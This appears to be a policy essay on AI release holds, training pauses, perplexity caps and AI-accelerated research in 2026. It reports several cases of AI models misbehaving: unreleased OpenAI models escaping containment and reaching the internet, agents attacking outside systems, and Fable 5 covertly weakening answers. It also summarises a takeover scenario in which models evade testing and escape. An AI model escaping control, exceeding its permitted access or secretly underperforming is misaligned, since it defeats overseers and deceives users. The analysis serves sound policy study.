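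Outsiders can rarely check any of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the strongest models that four companies had internally: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In return, METR let the companies redact private information and withdraw without explanation, and it tried not to invite comparisons between their capabilities. The gaps at Google and Meta are therefore much harder to estimate than those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

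### How an unreleased model helps to build its successor

A company can use a model it has not released to help develop the next one. A researcher might give the model an idea for improving training, and the model would write the code, run a small experiment, fix any crashes and report the result. The researcher would then drop the ideas that fail and combine the rest into the plan for the next large training run. The model can also write practice problems and sample answers to train its successor. Once the successor is ready, the researchers can use it for the same work, and if it does that work better, they should finish the following model even sooner.

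Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. It also reports that Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

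Claude can also carry out a whole research project if people define it precisely enough. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

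Faster coding speeds up a project only as far as the other steps allow. In this invented example, a research project takes 100 days without AI, and AI speeds up only the coding and analysis.

| Step | Days without AI | AI works 5 times as fast | AI works 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Analysing results | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Choosing experiments and checking work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
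| Waiting for experiments to run | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.67 times | 1.82 times |

The first AI model saves 40 days, but the second, which is twice as fast, saves only five more. Even a model that coded and analysed instantly could not get the project below 50 days. If people had to spend ten extra days checking what the AI had written, the first model's speed-up would fall from 1.67 to 1.43 times.

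Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company already has another copy of Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Researchers can also accept code they don't fully understand. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that this makes some kinds of error more common but is rarely disastrous in AI research, where most experiments are small and self-contained.

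A team can shorten the waiting by running more experiments at once, but that takes more chips. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, more than twice as often as data. The agents need chips too, which leaves fewer for the experiments they are supposed to speed up. A release hold may ease this shortage a little by freeing chips that would have served customers.

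Choosing experiments is the step that AI seems furthest from taking over. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. This shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly.

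### What the companies have measured

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

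The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran. If ten agents run in parallel for an hour, they add ten hours to the total, whether or not they produce anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure therefore doesn't show a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. OpenAI also expects research as a whole to speed up by less than such numbers suggest.

Two of OpenAI's other measurements relate more directly to research. The number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, although the company's compute had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an AI system, generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least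 once.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar concerns about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It cited its own research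 on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

Even if the poll's answer of four times is accurate, research would not be moving four times as fast, because it depends on more than people's output. Anthropic's own estimate of the overall effect is much lower. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI, but the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is still a company's judgement about itself, but it is more consistent with the other limits on research speed than the poll's figure is. The effect probably also varies between companies. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that engineers at Anthropic gain more from AI than those at OpenAI, who gain substantially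 more than those at Google DeepMind.

These figures compare research using AI with research using none, or with research in earlier years. A company's gain from an unreleased model should instead be measured against the best model it would otherwise have used. METR came closest to this in its experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, where it measured a speed-up of 1.8 times on one task. If half of all research time went on work of that kind and the other half didn't speed up, research overall would move about 1.3 times as fast.

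On that assumption, Anthropic's researchers would have done about 19 weeks of work in the 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out. The true gain was probably smaller, since they could have used Opus 4.7 and then 4.8 instead for part of that time. Rivals could not use Mythos Preview for their own AI research during those weeks. A hold lets the developer keep this help to itself for longer, so it can widen the developer's lead over its rivals even if it doesn't make the developer any faster.

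### Did Mythos speed up the next release?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, just over seven weeks after its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. If Mythos had greatly sped up their research, Opus 4.7 might have been unusually good for its date. To check for such jumps, Anthropic fitted a straight line through the index scores of eight earlier models, up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, but Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error, so access to Mythos had not visibly improved the next release.

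But seven weeks is too short for a large effect to show. At 13.6 points a year, ordinary progress adds 1.9 points in that time. Even if Mythos had doubled the speed of research from the first day, and every gain had gone straight into Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7 would have scored only 1.9 points higher. Anthropic had probably settled most of its design before Mythos was available, so most of any benefit would have gone to later models.

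The result doesn't rule out help from Mythos either. Anthropic might, for instance, have used Mythos to write some of Opus 4.7's training data, and Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the line without that data. Comparing the two models is also awkward because Anthropic sells Opus as a smaller, cheaper model than Mythos, and a smaller model can stay on the old trend while the company's research speeds up.

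Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's jump in capability to advances by its human researchers, so the jump does not prove that there is a feedback loop. It also may not be unusual by other measures. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, which had already become steeper in early 2024. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

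The models from later in 2026 are a better test, because Anthropic developed them with months of access to Mythos. Its public models improved by about 23 points a year between June and November, up from 13.6 before, and its internal models improved even faster. Anthropic may have changed the benchmarks in its index since April, which would make the two rates hard to compare. Anthropic's spending on compute had also grown quickly. A feedback loop could explain the faster progress, but so could more chips and better ideas from people.

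### Will the strongest research models stay inside?

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

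| Reason to keep the models internal | Interviews | Reason to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors would use them to catch up | 12 | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Compute is worth more in research than in serving users | 10 | Governments might intervene | 7 |
| Others could misuse or copy them | 6 | Some companies' culture or business model favours release | 6 |
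| | | Outside experts can find uses that the company can't | 4 |
| | | The secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

The argument about compute depends on how expensive AI researchers are. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, and few customers would pay that much for the same chips. The founder of a start-up, however, thought that people who worry about superintelligence forget that companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year", and so have to show investors that revenue is growing.

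The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The counts also depend on how one sorts the answers. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such models for their own use, a looser prediction than never releasing them.

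A year later, both groups were partly right. Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which can help with AI research, while keeping at least one stronger model for its own staff. One of the researchers had predicted a similar compromise, in which a company never releases its largest model but sells cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would then get part of the benefit that the company's researchers get from the largest model.

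Mills found that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026 whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the models were too hard to control to release, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Another suggestion was to sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the underlying model. If that worked, a company could earn money from a model it never released, and the main commercial reason for releasing it would be much weaker.

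## Does stopping training do what stopping release does not?

In a training pause, the reverse of a release hold, a developer stops building stronger models but keeps selling the ones it has. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, and its second pause stopped work that had mostly continued during the year's release holds. Both pauses were too short to show how much progress the company lost. A longer pause would probably delay a developer by less than the length of the pause, because ideas, chips and data build up in the meantime, and it would delay the frontier only if close rivals stopped too.

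### OpenAI's two pauses

In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models for about two weeks. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

A second, broader stop followed in late September. A research model had found a way to reach the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI announced the stop several days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that it covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, meaning software that a model operates itself. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed, without internet access. The stop therefore lasted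 at most 33 days counting from the escape, or about four weeks counting from the announcement.

Customers kept their access to OpenAI's released models throughout, and the company held its developers' conference on 29 September, during the pause.

| | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the strongest models | Stopped | Continued |
| Staff use of the strongest models | Mostly stopped | Continued |
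| Sales of existing models | Continued | Continued |
| What customers lost at the time | Nothing | Access to the strongest finished model |
| Length | Up to 33 days | 105 days |

The largest difference from an ordinary release hold is that internal use also stopped. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that internal use of the most advanced models resumed along with reinforcement learning. The stop had at least one exception. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences and find the gaps.

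OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses included time and the work already done on the model that had reached the internet, because OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a fresh run instead.

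The rest is hard to see from outside. At the frontier's earlier pace, even 33 days of lost progress would be only about 1.5 index points, too little to detect in a single model's score. OpenAI's later models weren't obviously delayed either. GPT-6.2 Astra was public by mid-November, and a stronger internal model existed by then. But OpenAI may have pretrained both before September, and reports of the restart mention only reinforcement learning, so pretraining may never have stopped.

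Anthropic's internal models kept improving during OpenAI's pause. If Anthropic already had the strongest one, the pause could have slowed OpenAI without slowing the internal frontier.

### What builds up during a pause

During a pause in training, researchers can still run small experiments and build up ideas to try at full scale later. Chips ordered earlier keep arriving. Customers keep using the existing products, which brings in money and shows the developer where its models fail. When the pause ends, the developer can use all of this at once, and it may progress faster than normal for a while. Writers on AI policy call this stored potential an overhang.

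The chips a developer adds during a pause could be a substantial gain on their own. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year. If its stock of chips grew at the same rate, it would have about 10% more chips after a 33-day pause and about 73% more after six months.

Suppose a developer normally gains one unit of capability a month and stops all large training runs for six months. Without those runs, its researchers find improvements at half the usual rate, so after six months they have three units' worth saved up. They build these into new models over the next three months, on top of their normal progress.

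| Month | No pause | Pause, nothing saved | Pause, half saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

If half the ideas are saved, the six-month pause delays the developer by only three months. The developer also progresses at twice its normal speed between months 6 and 9, which is a problem if the pause was meant to let safety research keep up.

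*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that almost every way of slowing AI leaves a reserve that can be used later. A limit on training runs stores up unused methods. Moving chips from capability research to safety research leaves chips that the company can move back. Delaying the deployment of finished models leaves stronger models waiting. If stored methods leak or a rival steals them, the pause speeds up someone else's development.

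They still think a slowdown can be worthwhile. Catch-up makes it harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Keeping the limits in place or lifting them gradually could prevent that fast period.

American stem-cell scientists recovered much of their yearly output while the Bush restrictions still applied. Their case therefore can't show what happens when a stop ends, but the history of nuclear testing can.

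### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. Each had promised to stop, but they had signed no treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
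| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

All 59 Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 came in the last four months of the year, and they included the largest bomb ever exploded. The number of tests in 1962 is still the record for a single year.

Whether the two countries fully caught up depends on the baseline. Together they averaged about 80 tests a year in 1957 and 1958. At that rate they would have carried out 318 from 1959 to 1962. They carried out 244, or 77% of that, all in the final 16 months. But both had hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began, which inflates the 1958 figure. At the 1957 rate they would have carried out 192, so on that baseline they more than made up the loss.

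Work that didn't need a full explosion had continued in the meantime. The weapons laboratories went on designing bombs, and Los Alamos ran a few dozen small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. Factories kept building the designs that already worked, much as OpenAI kept selling finished models while it trained no new ones. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, from about 7,300 warheads to about 22,200.

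Preparation affected how quickly each side resumed testing. Soviet scientists had weeks of secret notice. The Americans had let their readiness slip and didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A developer that expects a pause to end soon has a similar reason to keep its next training run ready.

The number of tests is a crude measure of progress in weapons, and catch-up is probably weaker in AI because a new AI model, unlike a bomb, can help design its successor. If a pause also stops internal use, researchers would still have older models, but they should save up fewer ideas than they would with the newest one.

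The three governments signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so testing moved there. The United States eventually carried out 815 of its 1,030 tests underground, and the Soviet Union 496 of its 715. The treaty removed most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but it did not stop weapons development. In that respect it resembles a release hold, while the earlier moratorium resembles a training pause.

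### The proposals to pace development

Most proposals from AI companies in late 2026 asked for slower development, not a stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders to confirm it. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

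Amodei's plan began with evaluators embedded at each company. The companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

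*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It again called stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. But *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

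Anthropic's public models have recently improved at a rate of about 2.6 index points every six weeks. The six-week delay will probably reduce progress by less than that, since Anthropic can keep applying reinforcement learning to models it has already pretrained.

OpenAI's proposal, from Pachocki, is a series of common limits on development based on perplexity and other measurements. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, so a limit in that range would affect development almost immediately.

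In an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman make a broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but each increase would first require safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data but saw three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3.

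Developers could also easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective, or the way it splits text into tokens, for reasons that might be genuine.

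Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's August pause had stopped this stage of training, which a limit on loss alone would not restrict.

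In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica repeats Anthropic's point that companies could also use the time to find better training methods, which would help them catch up once training resumes. Kaplan would therefore track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as loss.

### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

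Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, offers the only direct estimate. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well the pretrained model behind each one predicted text that none of them had seen. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from two things, its log-perplexity and its release date:

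score = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c, the rate at which scores rise when perplexity stays the same, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If frontier developers behaved the same way, capping perplexity would roughly halve the pace of progress, so a year under a cap would bring about six months of normal progress, not counting any catch-up. Ivanov calls halving the most a cap could achieve, although his interval allows for a cut of 25% to 65%.

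The estimate assumes that gains from pretraining and gains from later training are independent. If reinforcement learning works better on a stronger pretrained model, its gains would shrink under a long cap and progress would slow by more than half. Progress would slow by less than half if companies moved their chips and researchers into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects. The estimate also assumes that nobody games the measure.

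Ivanov considers it "far from given" that the result transfers to closed models. Open-weight developers can raise their models' scores without improving pretraining by distilling the leaders' models. The leaders have no better models to distil, so their scores might rise less at a fixed loss.

OpenAI's history suggests that capabilities can keep rising quickly under a cap on loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 came out only 11 months later and scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. A cap on loss in May 2024 would not have prevented that jump, because it came from a new way to train models to reason. OpenAI may not find another method as good, but a cap would give it a strong reason to look for one.

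Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap on loss. They still support the cap as a first standard that companies could strengthen. They would prefer a standard that also restricted research into better pretraining methods, since that would leave less to catch up with later.

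### Would rivals stop too?

A developer that pauses alone can lose its lead to a less careful one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls a pause by the leader "burning a lead" and points out that it can last only as long as the lead before others catch up. Chinese developers are some months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but those two are much closer to each other, so neither could pause for long without falling behind the other.

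Carlsmith doubts the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country races and wins, 60% if its rival races and wins, and 10% if neither races. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and victory may not be worth that. Each side then wants to do what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to slow down could change both sides' choices.

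The argument holds only if both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government may race anyway if it thinks the risk is imaginary. He is more hopeful about rules within one country, where a state can bind every company at once, than about agreements between countries. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing lasted until one party decided to leave, and it did not bind France, which had never joined and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

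Even American companies can't simply agree among themselves. Competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. According to TechSpot, Altman's public backing for Amodei's September proposal had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree.

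### Who would check, and who would decide?

Customers can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is training one. While OpenAI's frontier training was on hold, the public had little evidence of the pause except OpenAI's announcements.

The nuclear negotiators had a similar problem. Instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but they couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered three. The governments therefore banned the tests they could detect and allowed the rest. AI companies and governments could easily make the same bargain, with strict rules on public release and looser ones on training.

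A limit on loss is at least measurable, but companies' figures are hard to compare, both because each company uses its own code and because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that a company that splits text into more tokens gets a lower perplexity per token. By that measure, Anthropic would look closer to any limit than OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build one shared test. Checking for deliberate cheating would take more access. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Amodei would address this with the embedded evaluators, who would see training as it happened.

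Dave Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the companies would still be supervising themselves. Inspectors inside banks have influence because the law puts them there and they are backed by large fines, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may end up working for it. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and hadn't been worried enough to delay its share sale.

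Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run is a partial answer to Karpf's objection, because the company gave up time while rivals were free to continue. Amodei had also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and his November essay proposed legislation. Neither step removes the objection, because Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and can shorten it, and OpenAI restarted training in October after testing its own fixes.

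## Is it worth delaying release if development continues?

Delaying release can be worth it when the danger comes from what outsiders might do with a model and someone can use the time to reduce that danger. A delay does little to reduce the danger of a company using the model to build a stronger one, and may increase it, because nobody outside the company can examine the model in the meantime.

### The argument against holding models back

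AI Futures Notes made the fullest case against these holds in July 2026. It focuses on two disasters, in which an AI takes control either to pursue goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. The argument has four premises.

1. The goals of an AI that is able to take over depend on the model that built it.
2. Developers use models for AI research before releasing them, so the decisive mistake is likely to happen inside the company.
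3. A hold on release leaves that internal use untouched.
4. The hold also widens the internal-public gap. The public, outside researchers and governments know less about what exists, and the company has more power over everyone else.

The post tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. It illustrates this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a model called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, with goals its makers didn't intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, by which time a safety check before release would be years too late.

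Even if the company planned to test the final model and never release it, the plan would probably fail, according to the post. A model that capable might behave well during tests, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, or escape. It would also be extremely useful, so competitors and governments would press for its release.

### Does the danger come before release?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and AI agents could pursue goals nobody gave them. A company can stop customers and staff from using a model, but the weights can be stolen as soon as training ends. METR accepted that testing before release prevents many harms by outsiders. It wanted companies to add earlier safeguards and did not argue for faster release.

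Events in 2026 support METR's premise. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that some internal models had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. But the AI Futures Notes argument depends on models passing bad goals to their successors, and no known incident involves this. In late 2026, AI was probably less than doubling the speed of research, and people still made most of the important choices. Models passing on bad goals will become more plausible as AI does more of the work.

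The claim that release holds don't affect internal use is mostly right, and it fits Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. The export order of June 2026 is a partial exception because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the post acknowledges that the order may have delayed internal use.

### Does a hold keep everyone else in the dark?

A company can withhold a model without keeping it secret. Anthropic at first did both with Mythos Preview. Its staff had the model for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, which it did not intend to release. The government's early ignorance came from the secrecy, which Anthropic largely ended while still withholding the model.

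Reading about a model is still a poor substitute for using it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the outsiders with access, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But most researchers could not check either claim, and they still could not check properly after Fable 5 came out, because the public version blocks most cyber work.

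Release doesn't necessarily spread power either, because a developer can release a model but limit customers' use of it for frontier AI development, the use that matters most for the AI Futures Notes argument. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

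Holding back a model can also give a government power over who can use it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. At the time, officials were helping decide which companies could use it to defend themselves.

### What defenders did with their head start

The best argument for withholding Mythos is that its limited release, Project Glasswing, gave defenders a head start. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. This is the most direct comparison between the withheld model and a released one, though Mozilla may have searched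 harder the second time.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had counted 129,000 verified flaws found by its partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Only some partners answered the survey behind the partner figures, so Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check this, because companies such as Microsoft fix their own software without announcing who found each flaw.

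The open-source results are easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, often at the maintainers' request. The count includes flaws found by other Claude models, so not all of them can be attributed to Mythos.

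VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are entries Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. On that wider count, fixes rose from 421 to 629 between VulnCheck's September and November reviews. VulnCheck's figures therefore make the recent pace look much slower than it was, though most reported flaws remained open on either count.

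Maintainers also rated many findings as less serious than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares their ratings for flaws that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

#### Was the head start long enough?

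Checking and fixing flaws took longer than finding them. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, which is less than the 90 days the software industry normally gives developers to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

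If Fable 5 had been released with its full hacking ability, attackers would have had that ability before many of the fixes were ready. Its safeguards preserved most of the defenders' advantage while letting everyone else use the model for other work. The Glasswing results are therefore good evidence for restricting a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence for withholding a whole model.

Defenders can also do a lot with a publicly available model. Anthropic's business customers used one, Opus 4.7, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in seven months. The businesses were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Wider access would help where too few people are able to fix flaws, though some of those who gained access would be attackers.

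VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have fixed the worst flaws before attackers could use them. The number therefore can't show how much damage an unrestricted Mythos would have done.

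### Where the two sides really disagree

Some of the disagreement over Mythos comes from different standards of harm. AI Futures Notes argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because models of that strength pose little risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic held it back because it could make severe cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Both could be right about the facts. Someone who cares mostly about extinction might accept a few months of worse hacking in exchange for a better-informed public, while someone who runs a hospital's computers probably wouldn't.

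They also differ on the long-term effects. AI Futures Notes expects a hold to reduce misuse in the near term, is unsure of its effect over roughly one to five years, and thinks it would probably increase misuse after that. It sees some merit in permanently keeping public models well behind internal ones so that defenders have better tools. But this would be expensive and take great discipline. If a much stronger model then suddenly reached the public, perhaps through theft, people would have had less practice with weaker ones.

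Nobody has measured how much a release speeds up rivals. A measurement would help, but it wouldn't settle whether delay is worthwhile. If holding a model back for three months extended the leader's lead by three months, people who trust the leader could hope it would spend the extra time on safety, but those who fear one company having too much power would object to the longer lead.

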